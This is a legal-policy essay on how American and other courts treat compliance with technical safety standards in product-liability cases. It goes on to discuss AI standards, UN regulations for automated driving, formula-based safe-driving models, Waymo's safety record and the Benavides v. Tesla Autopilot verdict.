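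Compliance probably helps defendants most against punitive damages. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a federal court in Georgia rejected a claim for punitive damages before trial because the forklift met the standards of ANSI and OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Punitive damages usually require something like conscious disregard of a danger, which is hard to show when a company followed the published safety rules. Such a company could still have to pay ordinary compensation.

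A standard has to apply to the party it is used against, whatever its purpose. An Ohio court refused to let a toolmaker use a hammer standard to argue that an injured man had misused his hammer, because jurors might have thought the standard bound the injured man. Several courts have kept OSHA rules out of cases against manufacturers because the rules are addressed to employers. With AI, one company may train the model, another may build an application on it and a third may put it into use, so lawyers will often be able to argue that a standard was meant for somebody else.

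The clearest exceptions to the main finding come from legislation. In 2003 Michigan's highest court applied a state statute that, with some exceptions, made federal approval of a drug a complete defence for its manufacturer. A weaker Texas law presumes that a car's manufacturer is not liable if the car met federal safety standards, but a plaintiff can rebut this by showing that those standards were inadequate.

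### Standards published after the accident

Lawsuits take years, and by the trial a committee may have published a stricter standard. Courts distinguish between using the later standard to show what was possible earlier and using it to show what people knew or expected then.

In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiffs use an ANSI standard's stability requirements to support their argument that a safer design had been feasible, even though the standard came out after the manufacturer had made the machine. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), by contrast, Mississippi's highest court held that a 1975 standard from the IEEE, an engineering association, could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. It ruled this way even though the committee had presumably been discussing the subject before it published the standard.

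Suppose a chatbot fails to recognise that a user is in danger in 2025, and a standard published in 2027 requires chatbots to detect such conversations. The plaintiff could offer the standard as evidence that detection was feasible in 2025, but not as proof that careful developers were already expected to provide it. Even to show feasibility, the plaintiff would need an expert to establish that the necessary methods existed in 2025, because something that works in 2027 may not have worked two years before. Jurors who hear that the safeguard is now compulsory may also blame the developer for not having had it earlier, whatever the judge tells them about the purpose of the evidence.

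### Why the fight is often about the expert

Jurors usually cannot judge whether a company trained or tested a model competently without help from an expert. In federal court, the judge must first decide whether the expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. If the judge excludes it, the plaintiff may have no other way to prove a technical defect, and the case can end there.

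Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often courts treat standards as a question of evidence. An expert who applies a recognised standard to the facts looks less like someone offering a personal opinion for a fee. But in *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* (2018), a federal court in Kentucky excluded an expert's opinion on warnings because the expert had referred to a safety standard without applying it. In *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics* (2015), a court in New York rejected an expert's analysis based on OSHA rules, because nobody had shown that manufacturers followed them, but accepted the same expert's analysis based on a mechanical engineering standard.

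Experts can also testify without a standard that exactly fits. In *Jaycox v. Terex* (2021), a federal court in Missouri allowed an expert to use "equivalent" standards where none covered the product, and left the jury to decide how much weight to give the comparison. This could matter a great deal for AI in the next few years, since experts will often have to rely on older standards for software safety or cybersecurity.

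### Pennsylvania keeps compliance from the jury

American courts disagree most about standards in strict product liability cases. If a manufacturer's care is irrelevant, whether it followed a standard may be irrelevant too.

Michael Sullivan was badly hurt when he fell through the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold as it collapsed. He argued that users could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer, Werner, had an expert ready to testify that the scaffold met ANSI and OSHA standards, but the trial judge excluded this evidence. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA at all. When the jurors asked to examine a scaffold, the defence lawyers first had to cover its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

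Mundy (2023) defended the exclusion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case. Pennsylvania follows an older statement of product law under which a seller is liable even after taking "all possible care". The jury must weigh the product's dangers against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. Mundy reasoned that evidence of compliance shows only that an outside organisation would approve of the product, which distracts the jury from the product itself. The manufacturer can presumably still present the features that earned the approval. For example, an engineer could tell the jury how much force it takes to turn a pin, but not that ANSI considers this enough.

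Werner replied that without the standards, jurors must rely on paid experts or guess how to balance safety against cost. This objection is serious if the committee balanced the two carefully. Justice Donohue, the fourth justice who voted to uphold the verdict, pointed out that nobody could tell whether it had, because Werner had never put the standards themselves before the trial court (*Sullivan, M., et ux. v. Werner Co., Aplts*, 2023).

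Donohue described ANSI's standard for metal ladders to show what a judge would need to know. An association of ladder manufacturers and suppliers paid to produce it. No interest group could hold more than a third of the committee's seats, but manufacturers test their own ladders for compliance, and the committee based the requirements on current designs and materials. Donohue asked whether the scaffold standard was similar and so merely approved existing custom. If it was, Hand's warning that a whole industry may lag behind applies to the written standard too.

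*Sullivan* carries less authority than Hurwitz and Lu's account suggests. Only three of the six justices supported a general ban on compliance evidence. Two dissented, and Donohue agreed with the result because of gaps in the record. Bexis (2024), a defence lawyer in the appeal, explains that the decision therefore sets no precedent. The intermediate appeals court's 2021 ruling, which also excludes the evidence, still binds Pennsylvania's trial courts. Federal courts hearing Pennsylvania claims apply federal rules of evidence, and a federal appeals court allowed compliance evidence in a 2011 bicycle helmet case. Whether a jury hears such evidence can therefore depend on whether the case is in state or federal court.

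A manufacturer can still win without evidence of compliance. Bowes (2026), in *McDonnell v. MTD Products, Inc*, upheld a verdict for the maker of a lawnmower that had mangled a man's foot when he slipped on a steep slope. The trial judge had excluded compliance evidence, although the plaintiffs complained that some of it reached the jury anyway. The defence expert had recreated the accident on a tilting table and testified that the plaintiffs' proposed safer design might not have prevented the injury. Even Mundy's approach allows this kind of evidence about the product.

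### California admits custom for a limited purpose

In April 2010 William Kim lost control of his 2005 Toyota Tundra on a wet mountain road, and the crash left him quadriplegic. He and his wife argued that the pickup was defective because electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help prevent a skid, was only optional. Toyota had made it standard on some of its SUVs. But no manufacturer had made it standard on a 2005 pickup, and only Toyota offered it as an option. The jury heard this evidence and found for Toyota.

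The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Kruger (2018), in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp*, agreed that a manufacturer cannot escape strict liability by showing that it acted as reasonably as its competitors, because they may all be selling a defective product. But the competitors' independent decisions may reflect research and experience in balancing safety, cost and usefulness, so evidence of them can help a jury judge the design. The party offering the evidence must show that it bears on causation or on this balance. The judge can still exclude it if it is likely to mislead the jury or take too much time. If the judge admits it and the other side asks, the judge must explain its limited purpose to the jury.

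How much we can learn from the competitors' decisions depends on why they made them. One of the Kims' experts estimated that stability control would have cost Toyota $300 to $350 a truck. If an accident like Kim's causes a $10 million loss (an invented figure), paying $350 for the feature is worthwhile as long as it prevents at least one such accident for every 28,600 trucks or so. Other manufacturers' choices are evidence of whether it does only if they had looked into the accident rate themselves. Toyota's product planner testified that pickup buyers were sensitive to price and uninterested in stability control, which suggests that the custom may have reflected what would sell.

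Justice Dato, who agreed with the result, made a similar criticism. Dato compared evidence of custom to telling jurors that a product had won an award without telling them the criteria, and thought the trial judge should have given them some instruction about the limits of that evidence. The *Sullivan* dissenters later complained that Pennsylvania unfairly lets plaintiffs show that a product failed a standard but does not let manufacturers show that it passed. Dato had already offered an answer, which was that other companies' use of a safety feature shows that the feature is feasible, but its absence from all their products does not show that leaving it out was safe.

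The two cases conflict less directly than they seem to. *Kim* was about what manufacturers did, and the Kims themselves accepted that written technical standards could be legitimate evidence of research. California is thus probably more open to written standards than to custom, while Mundy would exclude both. Pennsylvania is also nearly alone in excluding evidence of compliance. Werner's lawyers counted at least 45 other states that admit it. The better approach is probably to admit it when someone can explain what the committee tested and why it chose its limits, so that the jury can judge those reasons as well as the fact of compliance.

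### Four kinds of AI standard

Hurwitz and Lu divide AI standards into four families, which would prove different things in court.

Process standards include the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary guidance, and ISO/IEC 42001, under which an organisation can have its system for managing AI certified. In a negligence case, following either could help show that a developer looked for risks and acted on what it found. A plaintiff might reply that the process did not cover the danger that caused the injury, such as a teenager discussing self-harm with a companion chatbot. In a strict liability case the certificate should count for much less, because it concerns how the company behaves. Mundy's reasoning would exclude it, and even under *Kim* a company would struggle to connect it to the safety of a particular design.

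Performance and testing standards are closer to the engineering standards that courts already know. A test of how often a model gives dangerous instructions could help prove a defect or show that a safer model was feasible. But much of this work still consists of developers' reports on their own models, and courts tend to trust a stable, well-tested method more than one that seems designed to support a particular argument.

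Deployment standards cover precautions such as age checks, monitoring and incident response. They suit negligence claims because they describe what a careful operator does day to day. A company's own written policies may be the most detailed standard available, and ignoring its own safety rule can be evidence of negligence if doing so increased the risk.

Labelling standards govern what companies say about their products, for example by fixing the meaning of terms for automated driving. They can support claims of deception or inadequate warning even when nobody can prove a design defect. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court in Maryland allowed expert evidence that a company had advertised compliance with ASTM standards without testing for it. An AI company that advertises compliance with a standard risks facing similar evidence.

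### Will AI standards define reasonable care?

Hurwitz and Lu predict that AI standards will enter American tort cases as evidence but will not, at least in the near term, define the duty of care. The older cases support this prediction. If courts do not let a mature ladder standard settle what was reasonable, they have even less reason to defer to an AI standard written before much is known about accidents. AI developers are also not a licensed profession like doctors, whose customs courts usually accept as the standard of care. In Europe, the effect of the AI Act's presumption of conformity on a claim for damages depends on each country's law.

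The prediction may not hold in Pennsylvania's state courts, where a developer facing a strict liability claim might not be able to use its compliance as evidence. Legislatures could also prove it wrong by giving compliance more weight, as Michigan and Texas did for other products, and federal preemption could keep some claims from reaching a jury.

A standard can also have great influence without formally defining anything. If a judge excludes the plaintiff's expert for lacking a recognised method but admits a defence expert who relies on the NIST framework, the jury will hear only one account of what competent developers do. Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that courts may be tempted to treat well-known frameworks as good enough. The temptation will be strongest while there are few alternatives.

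## Self-driving cars: turning the careful driver into a technical requirement

Courts have long measured motorists against an imaginary good driver. In British criminal law, driving is careless if it falls below the standard expected of a "competent and careful driver". Jurors can apply this standard without numbers because most of them drive, but an engineer can't test software against it until somebody decides how quickly the careful driver reacts, how hard she brakes and how much room she leaves.

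The main international attempts to turn the careful driver into a technical requirement come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body in Geneva. Governments vote there, and many of its regulations become law in the countries that apply them, which makes them stronger than ordinary technical standards. But committees draft them, with engineers from carmakers and standards bodies working alongside officials. In 2020 WP.29 specified a reaction time for the careful driver. The rules it adopted in 2026 cover a much wider range of vehicles but include no such figures.

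### A driver who reacts in 1.15 seconds

UN Regulation 157, which WP.29 adopted in June 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the person in the driving seat does something else but stays ready to take over on request. The regulation initially limited these systems to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

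Guidance annexed to the regulation defines "preventable" by simulating a skilled and attentive driver. Suppose a slower car starts to move into the lane. Once it has strayed 0.375 metres sideways, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach their full deceleration of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). The automated system must avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided, and any other collision counts as unpreventable.

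At 60 km/h a car covers 19 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, and it needs about 42 metres in total to stop. American road designers assume a reaction time of 2.5 seconds when they work out how far ahead a driver needs to see, which would bring the total to about 65 metres. The longer time suits road design because roads have to be safe for slow drivers, but a regulator who used it would let software react just as slowly.

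The body of the regulation has a simpler test for the same situation. The system must avoid the collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres. A delay of 0.35 seconds looks superhuman, but the test applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Together these give the system 1.07 seconds, close to what the simulated driver gets.

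Manufacturers can build to figures like these. In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz won approval for a system that drove at up to 60 km/h, the maximum allowed at the time. The driver model's weakness is that it covers only a car cutting in, a car ahead braking, and a car ahead swerving away to reveal a slower one. These situations recur constantly on motorways, and Kaplow thought detailed rules were worth writing for situations that recur often. The model is little help with a child beside a parked van, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

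### Regulation 185 and the missing numbers

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which have the same technical requirements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both apply from Level 3 upward on the automation scale of the engineering association SAE. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some conditions but needs a person ready to take over, while higher levels don't. The American, Chinese and European delegations voted for the global regulation, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

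The two texts differ in legal force. Regulation 185 is for places where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, and each must recognise the others' approvals. The global regulation is for countries including the United States, Canada and China. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) point out in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that it has no effect in these countries until each writes it into national law. Regulation 185 is not yet binding either. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, so it should enter into force at the end of January 2027.

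Both texts require an automated system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It must obey traffic rules, and its driving "shall not cause collisions". Neither text defines these requirements by a maximum reaction time or a permitted accident rate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, found no quantitative performance requirements.

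The manufacturer has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A robotaxi maker might claim that its car will not hit pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. It would break this into smaller claims about detecting a person, predicting where they will go and braking in time, and support each with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads. The authority examines the argument and can run its own tests. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life, which auditors check. That half of the regulation works like a process standard. Regulation 157 is moving in the same direction. In September, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to the regulation's safety management provisions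 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

In May the UK proposed guidance that would recognise both "reference driver" and "behaviour-based" approaches to showing that a car matches a careful driver (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). The simulated driver of Regulation 157 is an example of a reference driver. A behaviour-based approach would presumably list things that careful drivers do, such as slowing down near a school, and check that the car does them. A later draft, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, that they can use more than one approach, and that no approach is presumed better.

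A manufacturer could choose a reference driver who takes two seconds to react, if it can persuade an authority that such a driver is competent and careful. Stricter authorities elsewhere would normally have to accept that approval. Autonomous ships have a similar arrangement, in which the company and the flag state decide what "timely" means. In both cases, there is a risk that the standard will depend on which authority the company asks.

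### Objections from carmakers and consumers

The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on the draft in January 2026, and two groups with very different interests made the same complaint. Consumer Reports (2026) called the comparison with a human driver foundational but insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the US market, objected that the test defines neither a baseline nor a way to demonstrate equivalence.

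Consumer Reports wants criteria that a regulator can enforce, and independent checks of each safety case, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its cars are safe enough. The Alliance would instead rely for now on another phrase in the text, the absence of "unreasonable risk", and let manufacturers continue to certify their own vehicles. But "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure than "competent and careful". The industry probably prefers it because it already appears in the American vehicle safety statute and does not require a car to match a human driver.

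The Alliance has a stronger argument about collisions. No driver can promise never to cause one, since sensors get blocked and stopping takes distance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that SAE proposed guidance that would soften the rule. If a car crashes while the manufacturer or the authority is testing it, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the automated system contributed, show before approval how it has dealt with the problem. For crashes after approval, the law of the country where they happen would also matter. Applying the word "cause" therefore still raises the question of fault, which the committee seemed to have replaced with engineering.

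American manufacturers also fear that a safety case would be used against them in court. It would record which hazards the company knew about, how likely it thought they were and why it accepted the remaining risk, which comes close to a written Hand formula analysis. A plaintiff's lawyer could demand to see it. The Alliance asked NHTSA to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions in litigation. The worry is understandable, and such a rule might encourage franker documents, but it would also deprive juries of some of the best evidence of what the company could foresee.

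The question is hypothetical in the United States for now. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, which the new text is not, and Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy it into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). China has moved faster. In July 2026 it published a mandatory national standard that will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the standard is quite specific about some behaviour. For example, if the person at the wheel of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes, aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and switch on its hazard lights.

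### After approval: reports, updates and learning

A safety case is a prediction, so the UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles on the road. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the conditions the system was designed for. Consumer Reports asked American regulators to collect the miles driven as well, because ten crashes in a million miles is a rate 100 times higher than ten in 100 million.

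Near misses may give earlier warning than crashes. In October the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of ordinary drivers. The researchers tested how well simple measurements separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good scores for such simple measurements, but they come from human driving, and software may crash in ways that following distance doesn't predict.

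The car may not learn from these events by itself. Sandhu and colleagues describe the framework as assuming that software will not change its driving through learning in the vehicle, and they treat this assumption as a prohibition. According to a document on AI that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the manufacturer can retrain a model but must validate the new version and release it through a controlled update. Otherwise, an authority that approved one driver would find a different one on the road a month later. The drawback is that a car that has met a new danger keeps its old behaviour until the update arrives.

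The rules fit less well where a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a path. Japan told the working group in October that such "end-to-end" systems can respond more flexibly to traffic, but that their decisions are hard to reproduce and the root cause of a crash may be hard to find. This makes the rules harder to apply, because they depend on arguments and root causes. The UK has found more basic problems, including requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. The group expects to finish draft amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

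### Britain's two tests

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same imaginary driver as the UN rules. The government can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. This legal test is more realistic than the UN's flat requirement to obey traffic rules, since even good drivers occasionally cross a white line to get past an obstruction.

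Ministers must define "acceptably safe" in a statement of safety principles. The Act requires them to aim for authorised vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads that are safer with these vehicles than without them. A vehicle could meet one standard and fail the other. Many human drivers are tired, drunk or distracted, so a system could make the roads safer on average while still driving worse than a careful person. A robotaxi that drives carefully might still add to the number of crashes if it draws passengers off trains. Parliament adopted both standards instead of choosing between them, but left the hard numerical choices to ministers.

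### Three voluntary standards

Private standards bodies have written technical standards that a manufacturer could use in its safety case. The standards mostly complement one another, and each leaves the final threshold for someone else to set.

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a car's camera works but the system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The manufacturer must look for situations in which the design falls short, including foreseeable misuse by the people in the car, and then reduce the risk. It must also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, typically through extensive simulation and road testing. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable and how much testing is enough.

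UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case and sets out what it should cover. Its lists of hazards and common oversights make it harder for a company to leave out an awkward subject, and it provides for independent assessment. It doesn't set an engineering method or a minimum driving performance, so companies could follow it with any combination of sensors and reach quite different levels of safety.

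Of the three, IEEE 2846 comes closest to describing driving. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include. For example, when the vehicle is following a car, the software must assume a limit on how hard that car can brake, but the standard gives no figure for it.

As late as 2025, no manufacturer of automated vehicles had publicly committed to conform to any of these standards, although the industry's engineers had helped write them. The industry came somewhat closer in February 2026, when the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, told NHTSA that manufacturers already satisfied obligations under established international standards. Its list included ISO 21448 but not UL 4600 or IEEE 2846. The association was arguing against extra paperwork, and its general statement is weaker than a promise by a named company that a customer or a court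 could hold the company to.

Given how American courts treat standards, such a promise would give a company little protection and give plaintiffs something to disprove. The standards can still come up in court even if the company promises nothing. Regulation 185 may give manufacturers more reason to make such a promise in Europe and Japan, where they will need a safety case anyway and might as well follow a recognised method for writing one.

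### How far behind is far enough?

The missing figures in IEEE 2846 matter a great deal, as one well-known model of safe driving shows. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. They wanted to turn the duty of care into formulas, so that a car that obeyed them would never be to blame for a crash. Their rule for the minimum distance behind another car is

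d = vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vr + ρ·a)² / (2·bmin) − vf² / (2·bmax)

The formula assumes that the car in front, travelling at speed vf, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at bmax. The car behind, travelling at vr, takes ρ seconds to respond and is still accelerating at a during that time. The first two terms give the distance it covers before it brakes. It then brakes at bmin or harder, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from its new, slightly higher speed. The formula subtracts the last term, which is the distance the front car travels while stopping.

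Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², bmin = 4 m/s² and bmax = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 441/8 − 400/16 ≈ 40 m

If the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls from about 55 metres to 37, and d falls to 22 metres. The formula still guarantees that the rear car won't hit the front one as long as the assumptions hold, so whoever chooses bmin sets the norm for how closely cars may follow. The original 40 metres is a gap of two seconds, which driving instructors commonly teach, while 22 metres is a gap of 1.1 seconds, which many people would call tailgating.

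The choice affects more than the two cars. If every car is five metres long and keeps the minimum distance, a lane can carry about 1,600 cars an hour with the larger gap and 2,700 with the smaller. Other drivers will also keep moving into a gap of 40 metres. But a car that relies on braking at 6 m/s² will throw its passengers forward and surprise whoever is behind when it has to brake that hard. A formula can show these effects, but someone still has to decide how to weigh them.

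The choice is public in Regulation 157, whose table of minimum following distances requires 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. With the other assumptions above unchanged, that corresponds to a bmin of about 4.4 m/s², near the cautious end. Under Regulation 185, a manufacturer could defend a different value in its safety case, and after a crash a plaintiff could ask why the manufacturer had not chosen a lower one.

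The guarantee against blame is also limited. Mobileye's definition of responsibility does not bind courts, so a car that kept the correct distance might still be at fault for failing to steer around an obstacle. The assumptions can also fail. On ice, a car may be unable to brake at even 4 m/s².

### Waymo's average and its November

Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the longest record of driving without a person at the wheel. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune*, November 2026).

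This is strong evidence about injuries in general, even though the company produced it, but weaker evidence about deaths. At the recent American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. An average also hides particular weaknesses. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* by Carscoops (2026).

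A careful human driver does not try to get past a police roadblock. The cars therefore failed the "competent and careful" test on those occasions, and the 82% figure does not change that. They may well have passed a test of overall safety that same week. Both judgments seem right, but they suit different decisions. The average is probably the most important number for a government deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all, but it is of little use in deciding whether to allow them near roadworks.

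Negligence law could not have dealt with the freeway incidents, which by Waymo's account hurt nobody, but California did not have to wait for an injury. If a car had hit a road worker, the worker could have sued for negligence without arguing that robotaxis are dangerous in general. Under the Hand formula, Waymo's failure to teach its cars to recognise the closure could be unreasonable if it could have done so at little cost, even if the cars were otherwise far safer than human drivers. The people the same cars had spared from injury would not be in court, and nobody knows who they are. Juries judge driving systems one crash at a time, as the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did in 2025.

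A good average safety record could still help the company against punitive damages. It could also matter if the precaution created a less obvious risk. Software that stops for anything resembling a closure would sometimes stop in live traffic, and the company could fairly ask the jury to count the resulting crashes.

### Judging the algorithm by the average

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that the law treat an AI system as negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same activity. He thinks that comparing AI with humans alone would set too low a standard, since AI should outperform people at many tasks, and that comparing it with other AI systems is often impossible because there are too few. The combined rate is always available where people already do the activity, and it falls as safer systems spread.

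An example with invented numbers shows how the standard changes. Suppose that, per 100 million miles, human drivers cause 100 injuries, company A's cars cause 20 and company B's cars cause 60. The combined rate is the average of these three rates, weighted by each group's share of the miles.

| Share of miles (human / A / B) | Combined rate | A, at 20 | B, at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 98.8 | reasonable | reasonable |
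| 50% / 40% / 10% | 64 | reasonable | reasonable |
| 30% / 60% / 10% | 48 | reasonable | negligent |
| 0% / 90% / 10% | 24 | reasonable | negligent |

B's software is the same in every row, but B becomes negligent because A's cars have replaced so many human drivers. If a third company then took 80% of the miles with a rate of 10, and A and B kept 10% each, the combined rate would be 16 and A would be negligent as well, although its cars are five times safer than the original human drivers. Diamantis intends this result, which resembles Coxe's view that the standard of seaworthiness rises with better equipment. A fixed human benchmark would never put pressure on B to improve as other companies' cars became safer.

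Diamantis also expects the test to encourage firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those. The numbers give some reason to doubt this. In the third row, B's cars cause six injuries in every ten million miles. If liability drives B out of business, that rate will rise to ten for passengers who go back to driving themselves and fall to two for those who switch to A. The test improves safety only if enough of them switch to something safer than B, and we can't tell from the combined rate whether they will.

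A dominant company would meet this standard more easily because its own record makes up most of the average. In the last row, suppose A becomes careless and its rate doubles to 40. The combined rate rises to 42, so A, at 40, still counts as reasonable. If A had the whole market, it could never be negligent under this standard, however many people it hurt. Hand warned in *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole trade may lag behind, and here the whole trade would be one company. Excluding the defendant's own miles from the average would help, unless the only competitor were worse.

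A new company would have driven too few miles for its injury rate to be reliable. If the average rate is one injury per million miles, a company exactly as safe as average has about a one-in-four chance of two or more injuries in its first million miles, which would make it look at least twice as dangerous as it is. Courts would need to require enough miles before trusting the comparison, and they would need another test for claims by people hurt before then.

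The result also depends on what counts as the same kind of conduct. Waymo would compare all its miles with all the miles people drive in similar places, and would win easily on its current figures. A worker hurt at a freeway closure would compare only driving near freeway closures, where Waymo's record is much shorter and human drivers may do better. The narrower comparison is closer to what went wrong, but a court could narrow it so far that it has only one crash to count.

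## The Tesla Autopilot verdict: a jury judges a driving system

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly to blame for a woman's death in a crash involving Autopilot, its name for features that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. The jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* reached this verdict although the driver had been reaching for his phone when his car ran a stop sign. According to Insurance Journal, it was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot accident.

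The jurors gave no reasons for their verdict. The fullest account of the evidence is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which the trial judge, Beth Bloom, had decided a few weeks earlier which claims and experts the jury could hear. The order covers the evidence as it stood before the trial, some of which may never have come up in court.

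### The crash at Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The software limited its cruise control to 45 mph on this kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would no longer brake. The car kept steering itself and crashed 66 seconds after the message appeared.

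In between, McGee had dropped his phone and bent down to find it. "I dropped my phone, and looked down," he told the police, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

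An attentive driver would have had no trouble avoiding the crash. McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. It is less clear whether the car itself had time to help. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, noted that it had detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead. The reconstruction by Tesla's expert puts the Tahoe about 42 metres beyond the sign, so the car was roughly 103 metres from the Tahoe when it detected the sign. The simulated driver in UN Regulation 157 would need about 91 metres to stop from 62 mph, so automatic braking could have prevented the crash if it had started at that point. An alarm might not have been enough, because McGee first had to look up. The calculation doesn't show that software from 2019 could have recognised in time that the Tahoe was in the car's path.

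### What the jury had to decide

McGee settled with the victims separately, leaving Tesla as the only defendant. The plaintiffs brought four claims under Florida law, and Bloom dismissed two. The manufacturing defect claim failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that this car differed from Tesla's intended design. They suggested that mistakes by AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but Bloom did not accept that the technology's novelty excused them from proving one. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said.

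Two strict liability claims, design defect and failure to warn, went to trial along with a request for punitive damages. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs could prove a design defect by showing that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. They did not need to propose a safer design, but they proposed several, and much of the evidence would have suited an ordinary negligence case.

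### Monitoring the driver

Autopilot measured a driver's attention by the force of his hands on the steering wheel. If he ignored repeated warnings, it locked him out for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had found that he could resume Autopilot by pulling over and shifting the car into park and back into drive. Tesla's system recorded that he had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car and that, on average, he had Autopilot running again within two and a half minutes. It also recorded that he had already had one strikeout on the night of the crash and was one chime away from another.

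Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, proposed that each strikeout should suspend Autopilot for a week. Tesla replied that the earlier strikeouts would have fallen on different days under that rule, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been suspended that night. Bloom found this persuasive but let the jury hear Moore, who had also argued that the threat of losing Autopilot would have made McGee more careful. Moore's support for that claim was thin, since what he called an empirical study consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. But Tesla had since adopted a one-week suspension itself, and Bloom thought it could hardly deny expecting some benefit from the change.

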